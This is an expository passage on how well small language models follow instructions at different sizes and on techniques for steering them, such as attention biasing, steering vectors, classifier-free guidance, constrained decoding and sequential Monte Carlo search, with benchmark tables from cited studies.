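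The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) allows a fairly clean comparison by size. It covers models from Alibaba's Qwen team between 0.6B and 235B parameters, all instruction-tuned, and prompting them requires only a description. The models can answer directly or write out some reasoning first. The table shows strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval and scores on Multi-IF, a related test in eight languages where instructions accumulate over several turns of a conversation:

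| Qwen3 model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, with reasoning | Multi-IF, direct | Multi-IF, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 54.5 | 59.2 | 33.3 | 36.1 |
| 1.7B | 68.2 | 72.5 | 44.7 | 51.2 |
| 4B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 61.3 | 66.3 |
| 8B | 83.0 | 85.0 | 69.2 | 71.2 |
| 14B | 84.8 | 85.4 | 72.9 | 74.8 |
| 32B | 83.2 | 85.0 | 70.7 | 73.0 |
| 235B | 83.2 | 83.4 | 70.2 | 71.9 |

On IFEval, size makes a large difference up to 4B parameters and almost none after that. A 0.6B model fails almost half of the prompts. With about 540 prompts, a score near 83 has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the test can't reliably distinguish the 4B model from the 32B or the 235B. The 235B model uses only 22B of its parameters for any one token.

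Differences in training can matter as much as differences in size. With direct answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from the previous generation, scored 42.5 on IFEval, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 68.2. Within the older generation, a similar improvement took a model almost five times as large, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 71.2. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14B parameters, scored only 62.1. All of these models are instruction-tuned, so the tuning also has to be good, or at least the kind that prepares a model for this test.

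The Qwen team trains its small models partly by distillation, in which a large model acts as a teacher. The small model first trains on replies that the teacher generated. It then generates its own replies, and training moves its next-token probabilities closer to those of a 32B or 235B teacher. Matching these probabilities gives the small model much more information than a single correct answer would, because the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token. Size still matters, because someone has to build the large model, although the user never has to run it.

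MMLU allows a rough comparison with the large models of 2022. OPT-IML-Max, with 175B parameters, scored 49.1 on it zero-shot. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the exam, Qwen3 scored 44.6 at 0.6B and 64.4 at 1.7B when answering directly. By this measure, a current model small enough to run on a phone does better than an instruction-tuned model from 2022 that is about 100 times as large. The two versions of the exam aren't identical, and newer models may have seen some of the questions in training. Exam scores are also weak evidence about steering, but the evidence for the original claim about size came from similar tests.

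### Several instructions at once, and unfamiliar ones

The advantage of larger models is easier to see on harder tests. When answering directly, the 4B Qwen3 model is 2 points behind the 32B on IFEval but more than 9 points behind on Multi-IF. Some widening is expected, because small differences in accuracy compound when a reply has to satisfy several instructions. But Multi-IF also adds other languages, so some of the gap may come from the 4B model's weaker command of them.

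For unfamiliar instructions, the best comparison is between IFEval and IFBench. Qwen gives both scores for the 4B and 9B models of its 2026 generation, Qwen3.5, along with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 0.8B* page has the figures for the two smaller ones. All five models are instruction-tuned, and the scores are for answers with reasoning:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
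| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 44.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 78.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 89.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 69.0 |

The 4B model matches GPT-OSS-120B on IFEval but trails it by about 10 points on IFBench. Within the Qwen3.5 family, going from 2B to 9B adds 13 points on IFEval and 23 on IFBench. So a small model can follow the usual instructions about as well as a large one and still do worse on instructions its developers didn't anticipate. Those unanticipated instructions matter more for zero-shot steering, which aims to get a property that nobody trained the model to produce.

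Still, 59.2 is a high score for a model that fits on a phone, given that leading models scored below 50 in mid-2025. Better training may explain it, but familiarity with IFBench may also have helped. The benchmark's instruction types have been public since 2025, and Pyatkin and colleagues released training data of the same general kind with them. The 4B model doesn't show the same deficit on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, where it scored 49.0 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 45.3.

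The smallest models' scores also depend a lot on whether they reason before answering. Without reasoning, the 2B model's IFEval score drops from 78.6 to 61.2, below the older Qwen3-1.7B in the same mode. The 0.8B model does better without reasoning, at 52.1, and its developers warn that it easily gets stuck in a reasoning loop and may never finish its answer. Reasoning also takes time and drains the battery on a phone, so the 2B model's higher score isn't always achievable in practice.

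Phones impose other limits. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* tests small models, partly with IFBench, with each weight stored in 4 bits or fewer and at most 16,000 tokens of text. Qwen recommends allowing about twice that many tokens for the output alone, so Qwen's published scores may be higher than a phone user would get.

It isn't clear whether better training is closing the gap between model sizes. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Qwen3.5 with Qwen3 on an index of general ability and found that the larger models under 10B had improved more than the smaller ones. On IFBench, however, the model of about 2B gained 14.6 points over its predecessor, while the 4B model gained only 8.8 over an updated Qwen3-4B.

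### When the model family matters more than its size

A practical example shows how far apart small models can be. Masri, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Small Language Models and Small Reasoning Language Models*, had nine models rate messages from Linux servers by severity, from 0 (emergency) to 7 (debugging information). The prompt told the model to reply with a single digit and nothing else. They tried it without examples, with five fixed examples, and with the five most similar messages from a labeled collection of about 37,000. These are the accuracies for the three main families:

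| Model | No examples | Five fixed examples | Five similar messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.5% | 28.9% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.6% | 43.3% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.1% | 56.0% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.1% | 33.2% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.1% | 20.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.8% | 41.1% | 81.8% |

Without examples, even the smallest Qwen3 model did much better than the 3B Llama and the 4B Gemma. Within the Qwen3 family, the 4B model did no better than the 0.6B, so family mattered far more than size. One reason may be that the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, which took them 1.7 to 4.2 seconds per message, compared with less than 0.2 for Llama and Gemma. But reasoning alone doesn't guarantee success, since a 1.5B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored only 11.5%.

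None of these zero-shot results is good. Always answering 6, the most common level, would score about 21%, and picking one of the eight digits at random would score 12.5%. The Llama and Gemma models scored below both. They may have broken the single-digit rule or kept choosing a level that rarely occurs. Masri and colleagues found that Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, a 3.8B model that scored 9.2%, often broke the rule by adding an explanation.

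The task is hard partly because programmers don't assign severity levels consistently, so even an expert couldn't always infer the right level from the message. That helps explain why giving the models similar messages with known levels raised most of their scores so much. But Qwen3-1.7B, the best model without examples, did worse with them, and giving it one or three instead of five didn't help. Its zero-shot score would therefore have been a poor reason to choose it for a system that looks up examples.

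In *Small Language Models are Good Too*, Lepagnol, Gerald and colleagues (2024) tested zero-shot classification more broadly, with 72 models from 77M to 40B parameters, some base and some instruction-tuned. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible labels instead of having it write freely, so a model couldn't fail by adding an explanation. On 10 of 15 datasets, they found no significant relation between size and score. On two others, hate speech and film reviews, larger models did significantly worse.

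The comparison of 72 models is weaker evidence against an effect of size than it looks, because the models come from many families with different training, and those differences can hide one that would show up within a single family. The best scores on film reviews (93.3%) and business reviews (97.7%) came from a 783M model built on Flan-T5, whose instruction data include both of those datasets. The model had probably already trained on these tasks, so those scores aren't really zero-shot.

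Lepagnol and colleagues also found that instruction tuning made a significant difference for models with a separate part for reading the input, like T5, but not for models that only write from left to right. That fits the early conflict between the T0 results and those of Wei and colleagues. This limit can't be permanent, however, since the Qwen3 models write from left to right and follow instructions well at 4 billion parameters.

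### What this leaves open for base models

The IFEval and IFBench scores in the tables come from instruction-tuned models, but the original claim about size was based on results with base models and may still be true of them. In the reading-level experiment by An and colleagues, even an 8B base model performed close to chance when prompted.

Small base models have also improved at predicting text. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how much a model's predictions can compress new text. Lower percentages are better because good predictions need less space for corrections. Qwen3's base models average 8.72% at 0.6B, 7.75% at 1.7B and 7.15% at 4B. Minitron-4B, another base model, gets 7.84%, slightly worse than Qwen3's 1.7B model. Training can therefore make up for size in text prediction too, but a model that predicts text well may still continue an instruction instead of following it.

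Pyatkin and colleagues showed how quickly training can change that. They applied their reward method directly to a 7B Qwen2.5 base model, in runs that took about a day on eight GPUs. The resulting model, which was no longer a base model, scored 87.8 on IFEval, higher than any Qwen3 model in the table above. It scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, because it had learned to satisfy checkable instructions without becoming a useful assistant.

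## Controlling a small model from the inside

The arguments from size and from training both apply only when a model has to follow a written request. But a small model may be able to write questions even if it doesn't understand the instruction "Answer with a question" well. If so, changing its internal computation could make questions more likely without an instruction.

Hazarika and colleagues tried this on BART-base, a 140M-parameter model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Its encoder turns the whole input into vectors, and its decoder writes the reply. Each decoder layer applies self-attention to the reply so far and cross-attention to the encoded input.

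The researchers first fine-tuned the model on Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations between crowd workers. Each input contained a fact followed by the last five turns of a conversation. For example, a conversation about dancing might be paired with the fact that Bruce Lee won a cha-cha championship in 1958. The main goal was to make the model use the fact in its reply.

### Changing attention, layers and input

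Attention biasing multiplies each token's attention weight a by a bias b, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again:

new weight of token i = bᵢaᵢ / (b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bₙaₙ)

Suppose the input has only four tokens, two from the fact and two from the conversation, and the fact gets a bias of 5:

| | Fact, token 1 | Fact, token 2 | Conversation, token 1 | Conversation, token 2 | Fact's share |
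|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Bias | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | |
| After multiplying | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |
| After rescaling | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 56% |

The decoder now gets more than half of its information about the input from the fact. Hazarika and colleagues set the biases by hand, so this step involves no training.

Decoder mixing runs two decoders side by side and averages their outputs after every layer. One was fine-tuned on conversations. The other is BART's original decoder, which tends to copy its input because it learned to reconstruct it. The mixture should produce a reply that copies part of the fact.

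Context augmentation is for properties that don't correspond to any text in the input, such as asking a question. The researchers encoded example questions, averaged the resulting vectors, and placed the average before the encoded conversation. The averaging serves the same purpose as in a steering vector, but the model receives the average as extra input instead of having it added to the hidden state.

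### Using a supplied fact

Human raters compared the methods on 200 conversations. They scored replies for informativeness (1 to 5), fluency (whether the language was correct, 0 to 1) and relevance (whether the reply suited the conversation, 1 to 5). The top two informativeness grades require using the fact without inventing others. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the reply a human wrote, so lower is better.

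| Control of BART-base | Informativeness | Fluency | Relevance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 0.796 | 3.76 | 9.66 |
| Attention bias of 5 on the fact | 3.84 | 0.786 | 3.81 | 10.20 |
| Equal mixing of two decoders | 3.68 | 0.785 | 3.87 | 11.78 |
| Mixing, with a bias that rises to 5 during the reply | 3.82 | 0.751 | 3.89 | 12.59 |

All three kinds of control made the replies significantly more informative without significantly changing their fluency or relevance. Attention biasing improved informativeness the most and raised perplexity the least. It worked just as well when applied only to the top three decoder layers, but had no effect when applied to the bottom three.

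A bias of 50 would raise the fact's share in the four-token example to 93%. In the experiment, this bias increased the overlap between the reply and the fact from 0.28 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, but perplexity rose to 12.23. Hazarika and colleagues thought the text was probably still fluent, although they didn't have people rate it at that setting.

Using a supplied fact doesn't guarantee a good reply. In one conversation, a speaker mentions a cat with an official government title, and the supplied fact is a definition of "politician". With attention biased toward the fact, the model generates a reply that calls the title cool, raises the question of what kind of job it is, and then repeats the definition almost word for word.

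The human ratings probably understate this problem. For each turn, the researchers supplied the fact most similar to the human's actual reply, and the raters saw only conversations where the fact and the reply overlapped more than average. A real chatbot has to choose a fact before anyone has replied, so it would sometimes insert an irrelevant one.

The effect of decoder mixing also depended on the order of the input. When the fact came first, mixing raised the fact's overlap with the reply from 0.22 to 0.35. When the fact came last, mixing lowered the overlap from 0.21 to 0.17, perhaps because the copying decoder started with the conversation instead.

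### Questions and sentiment

Context augmentation did almost nothing by itself. With 1,000 example questions, the model asked a question in 58.6 of 200 replies, compared with 58.2 without control. The number rose to 70.4 when the researchers also gave the averaged examples an attention bias of 5 for the first few tokens of the reply. Adding decoder mixing raised it to the 83.4 reported in the first section. Raters found these replies about as fluent as before, and the drop in relevance from 3.70 to 3.55 wasn't significant.

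The result depended heavily on details that a user couldn't easily choose in advance. With all three methods active, taking the example questions from a reading-comprehension dataset instead of Topical-Chat raised the count from 83.4 to 114.0. Keeping the Topical-Chat questions but encoding them with the fine-tuned encoder instead of the original one lowered the count to 54.2, slightly below the count without any control.

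Hazarika and colleagues also tried more specific kinds of sentence, using short fragments such as "Do you know" as examples. A classifier that was right 83% of the time counted these sentences in 200 replies:

| Wanted sentence | Without control | With all three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 30.8 | 183.2 |
| Question with "what", "how" or similar | 10.8 | 105.2 |
| Question offering alternatives | 0.0 | 2.6 |
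| Feedback, such as "Wow that is a lot" | 72.4 | 141.4 |

The attempt to get questions with alternatives mostly produced more yes-or-no questions, whose number rose to 91.6. Questions with alternatives were rare in the training conversations, so the model may not have learned to write them. The fragments may also have been poor examples. In either case, the methods worked best on behavior the model already showed fairly often.

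Positive sentiment was harder to increase because the replies were already mostly positive. Five phrases such as "That's awesome" raised a classifier's average estimated probability of positive sentiment from 0.57 to 0.65. Context augmentation alone again had no significant effect.

### What the BART experiment can't settle

These results show that a 140M model can be controlled without following instructions, but not that it is as controllable as a large model, because Hazarika and colleagues didn't apply the methods to one. They used BART-large, with 406M parameters, only in separate experiments on training. Their conclusion compares BART-base with what others had reported about prompting GPT-3, so the model, method and task all differ.

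The conditions also favored BART-base. Fine-tuning had already taught it to hold conversations and use supplied facts, so control only had to adjust the balance between the two. The main property being controlled was the model's use of text already in the input, which is easier than, for example, writing in a formal tone.

The architecture matters too. When the researchers biased self-attention toward the most recent words of the reply, the text became ungrammatical, and its perplexity under GPT-2 rose from 40.2 to 142.6. They concluded that self-attention keeps BART's writing fluent, while cross-attention can tolerate interference. In most current chatbots, which have no separate encoder, self-attention handles both the user's message and the reply, so biasing it might do more harm than good.

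### Attention biasing in current models

Attention biasing works in current models if the bias is small enough. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) tested it on seven instruction-tuned models with 3B to 72B parameters. The user marks the instruction in the prompt. Wherever the marked text gets less than 10% of the attention, the method multiplies its weights by a bias equal to 10% divided by its current share, then rescales all the weights so they sum to 1. For example, an instruction with 4% of the attention gets a bias of 2.5, which raises its share to about 9.4%.

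The method needs only a description of the property, plus the marking. They tested it on IFEval and on HotpotQA, where the model has to answer a question using two relevant paragraphs out of ten. For HotpotQA, they marked the relevant facts instead of an instruction. These are the percentages of IFEval prompts with every instruction followed and of HotpotQA answers that exactly matched the reference:

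| Instruction-tuned model | IFEval, plain | IFEval, biased | HotpotQA, plain | HotpotQA, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42 | 53 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 54 | 52 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 51 | 54 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 | 54 | 59 | 64 |

Unlike the BART experiment, the IFEval tests compared models of different sizes. Biasing reduced the gap between the 3B and 72B Qwen models from 7 points to 2, but left the gap between the two Llama models at 3. It therefore helps small models at least as much as large ones, though only the Qwen results suggest that it helps them more.

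The IFEval gains may be larger than a user would see with ordinary prompts. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.2 on IFEval in the Qwen team's own test, which used a stricter scoring rule, but 47 in Venkateswaran and Contractor's. They had another model rewrite the prompts to separate the instructions from the task, which may have made the instructions easier to overlook. If so, some of the gain only offsets the effect of the rewriting.

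On HotpotQA, the 3B model stayed 12 points behind the plain 72B model even with its attention biased toward the relevant facts. The comparison favored biasing, because someone had already identified those facts. More attention to the right facts helps, but the model still has to combine them into an answer.

The output became incoherent when the researchers set an extreme target instead of 10%. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes this as a common weakness of methods with fixed settings, and proposes adjusting the steering strength at every step of generation instead.

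### Turning an instruction into a vector

Another approach is to extract the effect of an instruction and add it to the hidden state. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) did this for instructions from IFEval in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*. They paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same requests plus an instruction to answer in the JSON data format. They computed a steering vector from these pairs in the usual way, using the hidden state at the last input token, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction u.

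For format instructions, they didn't use one fixed steering strength. They calculated it at each token from the current hidden state h:

c = z̄ − h·u

Here h·u measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction u, and z̄ is the average of this value over requests that contain the instruction. If the average is 30, the method adds 18u when the current value is 12 and nothing when it is already 30.

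The method doesn't train the model, but it needs example requests as well as a description. Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o generate about 450 requests for each format instruction and used them to compute the vector and choose the best layer. If no layer helped on these requests, they left the model unsteered.

An instruction vector comes from the model's own processing of the written instruction, so it depends on the model's understanding more than a vector averaged from example questions does. It can fix a model that registers the instruction but doesn't reliably act on it, but it is useless if the model doesn't understand the instruction at all.

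*Steer Like the LLM* includes a rerun of the experiment with exact figures. All four models are instruction-tuned, and the table shows how often they followed format instructions, averaged over the types of instruction:

| Model | Neither | Vector only | Written instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6% | 39.1% | 66.8% | 79.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 11.9% | 29.0% | 72.5% | 81.7% |
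| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 19.8% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4% | 30.8% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

With the vector alone, the 2B model did at least as well as the 9B. Its lead is uncertain, since Stolfo and colleagues originally reported 30.1% for the 2B and 28.9% for the 9B. The written instruction worked much better than the vector for every model.

Using both the vector and a written instruction helped the two smallest models most, adding 12 points for Gemma 2 2B and 9 for Phi-3 Mini. It also lowered the coherence of their text by about 5 points out of 100, as scored by a judge model, while the 9B model's coherence barely fell. In the published version of the original experiment, Stolfo and colleagues marked the gain from adding the vector to the instruction as statistically significant only for Phi-3 Mini.

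### Which instructions a vector can carry

The results behind these averages vary widely by instruction. Stolfo and colleagues found that the vector alone worked better than the written instruction at getting both Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini to write entirely in capitals or entirely in lowercase. So both models could write in these formats but didn't always do so when asked.

A vector works poorly when the instruction contains a detail that changes from one request to the next. For example, one type of instruction asks the model to end with a particular sentence. Because the vector is an average over many such requests, each with a different sentence, it can't specify which one to write.

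Steering also can't supply a skill that the model lacks. Stolfo and colleagues tried to make models answer in 19 languages without a written instruction. For 17 of the languages, they found a layer where steering helped Gemma 2 9B. They found one for only 9 languages in Gemma 2 2B, probably because the smaller model knows fewer languages well. Other factors matter too, since they found one for 13 languages in the 3.8B Phi-3 Mini but only 7 in the larger Mistral 7B.

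Steering a model away from a word caused a different problem, because the vector for "don't use the word *fish*" made "fish" more probable. Apparently, the vector captured the word better than it captured the prohibition. Stolfo and colleagues instead computed the vector for including the word and subtracted it. This significantly reduced unwanted words in Gemma 2 2B, even when the prompt already prohibited them.

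Length is easier to control gradually. Asked for a film plot, Phi-3 Mini wrote 324 words without steering, 81 with a "be brief" vector at strength 20, and 23 at strength 40. At strength 20, the vector also helped the model stay within limits of one to five sentences.

Steering without a written instruction lowered answer quality slightly more than adding the instruction to the prompt did. Some individual failures were worse than that average suggests. When steered toward capital letters, Phi-3 Mini began repeating itself. In another steered answer, it listed Kentucky among the original 13 American colonies. A check for capital letters would have missed both problems.

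Some of the gap between vectors and written instructions comes from adding the vector in the wrong places. *Steer Like the LLM* replaces the calculated strength with a small trained function that sets the strength separately for each token. The function learns from replies in which the model followed the written instruction. With this steering at every layer, Gemma 2 2B followed 68.7% of format instructions without seeing them, about as many as it did when prompted. The 9B model followed 71.9%, well below its 85.7% when prompted. This method needs a function trained for each instruction, so it is further from zero-shot steering.

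Steering with a single vector for obeying prompts in general seems to work poorly. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports that one such vector lowered accuracy on IFEval from 20.9% to 9.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 30.3% to 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, but at twice the strength raised accuracy from 28.5% to 30.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. According to the paper, this is because the vector changes how a model expresses abilities it already has, without improving its ability to meet a constraint.

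### Using a tuned model's vectors in a base model

Vectors may also help base models, which respond poorly to prompting. Stolfo and colleagues computed format vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added them to the corresponding base models. Both base models followed more of the format instructions, whether or not the prompt contained them. The 2B base model did better with the tuned model's vectors than with vectors computed from its own hidden states.

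This works because instruction tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a direction that makes the tuned model write JSON has a similar effect on the base model. The result also suggests that the 2B base model could already produce many of these formats, and that its main difficulty was turning the written instruction into the behavior.

The practical use is limited, because anyone with the tuned model could prompt it instead. Taking vectors from a much larger model would be more useful, but its hidden state usually contains more numbers, so its vectors wouldn't fit the small model directly. Stolfo and colleagues suggest learning a way to convert vectors between the two models, but leave this to future work.

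## Controlling a small model through its word probabilities

An instruction that a small model fails to follow may still shift the model's word probabilities slightly in the right direction. For example, "Answer with a question" might raise the probability that a reply begins with "Do" from 20% to 30%. Most replies would still begin some other way, but a program can enlarge the shift before drawing the next token. A program can also enforce a rule without relying on the instruction, by removing every token that would break the rule. Both methods act on the token probabilities rather than the hidden state.

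### Amplifying a weak response

Classifier-free guidance enlarges the effect of an instruction. It comes from image generation, where it keeps pictures close to their written descriptions. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) credits Sanchez and colleagues (2023) with extending it to language models. At every step, the model predicts the next token w twice, once from the text x alone and once with the instruction c added. The program then combines the two predictions:

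new score of w = log p(w | x) + γ · [log p(w | x, c) − log p(w | x)]

Softmax turns these scores back into probabilities. At γ = 1, the result is the same as ordinary prompting, and larger values exaggerate the difference the instruction made.

Suppose there are only two possible first words, "Do" and "The". The instruction raises "Do" from 20% to 30%, which multiplies its odds by about 1.71, from 0.25 to 0.43. Guidance multiplies the odds by 1.71 once for every unit of γ. At γ = 3, they become 0.25 × 1.71³ ≈ 1.26, which is a probability of 56%. The table also shows what happens if the instruction has no effect or the wrong effect:

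| "Do" without the instruction | "Do" with the instruction | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 42% | 56% | 79% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 15% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

No value of γ helps if the instruction doesn't change the model's word probabilities, and guidance makes the error worse if the instruction shifts them the wrong way. So the method suits a model that responds to a request correctly but too weakly. It needs only a description and access to the model's probabilities.

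High values of γ can also promote odd words. Suppose the instruction raises an odd word from 0.01% to 0.1%, while "Do" again goes from 20% to 30%. Guidance boosts the odd word far more, because it became ten times as likely and "Do" only one and a half times. At γ = 3, the odd word's probability reaches almost 8% (if all other words shrink in proportion). *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* therefore adds a threshold that blocks any token whose probability is very low even with the instruction in the prompt.

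Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, mostly on tasks such as answering questions, reasoning, writing code and translating. They found that guidance improved results about as much as doubling a model's parameter count. On the LAMBADA last-word test, LLaMA-7B with guidance beat PaLM-540B.

Guidance predicts every token twice, which roughly doubles the computation, so using it to match a model of twice the size mainly saves memory. That matters on a phone, which then stores only one set of weights. The tests also mostly measured whether answers were correct, so we can't assume that guidance helps as much as doubling the model's size when the aim is a friendly tone or a question at the end.

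Guidance hasn't become a standard part of running language models, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026). One reason is probably the extra computation it requires. Another may be that instruction tuning already makes models respond more strongly to requests, which leaves less for guidance to amplify.

### Blocking tokens that break a rule

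An app that reads receipts might expect the model to return the price as a number, in the form `{"price": 4.98}`. Once the model has written `{"price":`, the program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid result, such as a digit. A quotation mark is invalid because it would begin text instead of a number. The program sets the probability of every invalid token to zero, rescales the others so that they add up to 1, and draws the next token from them. It repeats this for each new token and doesn't let the model stop until the closing bracket is in place.

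This technique is called grammar-constrained decoding because a grammar defines which texts are valid. For JSON, developers usually write the rules as a schema, which lists the required fields and their types. The guarantee is the same for a model of any size, because a token whose probability is set to zero can't appear, however high its original probability was. The result can be invalid only if it reaches the length limit before the text is complete.

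A valid form can still contain the wrong content. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured the two separately on 14 tasks, such as copying details from a business card or writing the commands for a web search. The table shows the share of outputs that matched the schema and a content score from 0 to 1, with and without a constraint program called XGrammar:

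| Model | Valid form, free | Valid form, constrained | Content, free | Content, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The Qwen3 and Phi models are instruction-tuned, but the paper doesn't specify which versions of the Llama models it used. The 1B Llama model with the constraint did much better than the 3B model without it. But the 3B model gained just as much from the constraint, so it stayed slightly ahead when both used it.

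Much of the improvement in content came from correcting the format. On the receipt task, Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4-mini gave the right prices but wrote them as text or with a dollar sign. When the constraint forced them to write numbers, their scores on that task rose from 0 to 1.

Chavan concludes that the remaining content errors depend on model size, which is plausible but rests on very little data. With only 14 tasks, each one contributes up to about 0.07 to the average score. Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.2 on one task and averaged 0.943, so it got full marks on the other 13. The failed task asked for two commands, one to search the web and one to send an email, and the model wrote only the search. The schema accepted a single command, so the output counted as valid.

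A stricter schema could have forced the model to write a second command, but it couldn't have ensured that the command was useful. The 1B Llama model did write both commands under the constraint and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

The delay depends mainly on the software. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare each schema and slowed most models by less than 4%. Outlines, an older program, took 2 to 5 seconds on average to prepare a schema and slowed four of the five models by 9 to 13%. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports much longer delays on school-level math problems, where models of 7B to 9B took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with constrained decoding as with a simple prompt. They also produced fewer usable correct answers than with an optimized prompt. Such delays don't seem inherent to the technique, since *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding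 via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) nearly matches the speed of unconstrained writing after some preparation for each grammar.

The loss of accuracy on math problems may be harder to avoid. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid schema can prevent a small model from writing out the steps it needs to solve a problem. To give the total of a receipt, for example, the model may need to write down partial sums first. If the schema allows only the final number, the model has to guess. A large model can do more of the calculation without writing it down, so the paper predicts that models under 3B will lose the most accuracy. Letting the model write its working freely and constraining only the final answer should avoid much of the loss, although the longer output takes more time.

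### Searching with several drafts

Blocking tokens can also lead a model into a bad sentence, even when it could have written a good one. Suppose a model begins 90% of its replies with "The" and 10% with "Do". A reply that begins with "The" ends in a question mark 1% of the time, and one that begins with "Do" does so 90% of the time. If we sampled many replies and kept only those with a question mark, 91% of them would begin with "Do":

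0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

A program that blocks invalid tokens can't exclude "The" at the start, because the reply could still end with a question mark. It therefore begins 90% of replies with "The" and forces a question mark onto the end, producing replies like "The weather is nice today?"

Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this problem by writing several drafts at the same time and comparing them along the way. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it for steering language models. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed it further. Their version repeats three steps until all the drafts are complete:

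1. Extend each draft by one token, blocking any that the grammar forbids.
2. Multiply the draft's weight by the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens, and by the result of any further checks.
3. Draw a new set of drafts in proportion to the weights, so that promising drafts get copied and poor ones disappear.

In the example, ten drafts might include nine that begin with "The" and one that begins with "Do". Forcing a question mark at the end multiplies the weight of each "The" draft by 0.01 and that of the "Do" draft by 0.9. The "Do" draft then has 0.9 of the total weight of 0.99, so the program chooses it 91% of the time, as it should. However, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten drafts begins with "Do". The program then has no good draft to choose, so the method still depends on the model occasionally producing the right kind of text.

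The further checks in the second step can be anything a program can compute from a half-finished text. For example, when the model writes code, the program can run the finished lines and drop the draft if they cause an error. Such checks are too slow to run for every token in the vocabulary but manageable for ten drafts.

Loula and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks. The models had to translate a described goal into a formal planning language, propose molecules that resemble drugs, and turn questions into database queries. They used instruction-tuned models for the queries and base models for the other two tasks. All the scores run from 0 to 1:

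| Task | 1B, free | 1B, blocking | 1B, ten drafts | 8B, free | 8B, blocking | 8B, ten drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning goals | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
| Molecules | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.517 | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |
| Database queries | 0.224 | 0.250 | 0.348 | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.620 |

With search, the 1B model beat the 8B model without it on planning goals and molecules, but not on database queries. When both models used search, the 8B model was better on all three tasks. Search narrowed the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.06 for molecules but widened it from 0.05 to 0.29 for planning goals. Whether search compensates for size therefore depends heavily on the task, and perhaps on how much the checks can detect. A program can detect an impossible molecular structure early. It can also check that a column in a database query belongs to the right table,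 but not that the query answers the question.

The search needs no training, but someone has to write a grammar and a check for each task. The molecule prompts contained 20 examples, so that result isn't zero-shot. The check for planning goals simulates a plan known to be correct, which many users wouldn't have.

Loula and colleagues call the overhead minimal because the extra checks rarely take more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but this leaves out the computation needed to write ten drafts. Ten drafts from a 1B model need roughly as much arithmetic as one draft from a 10B model, so beating an 8B model this way again saves memory more than computation.

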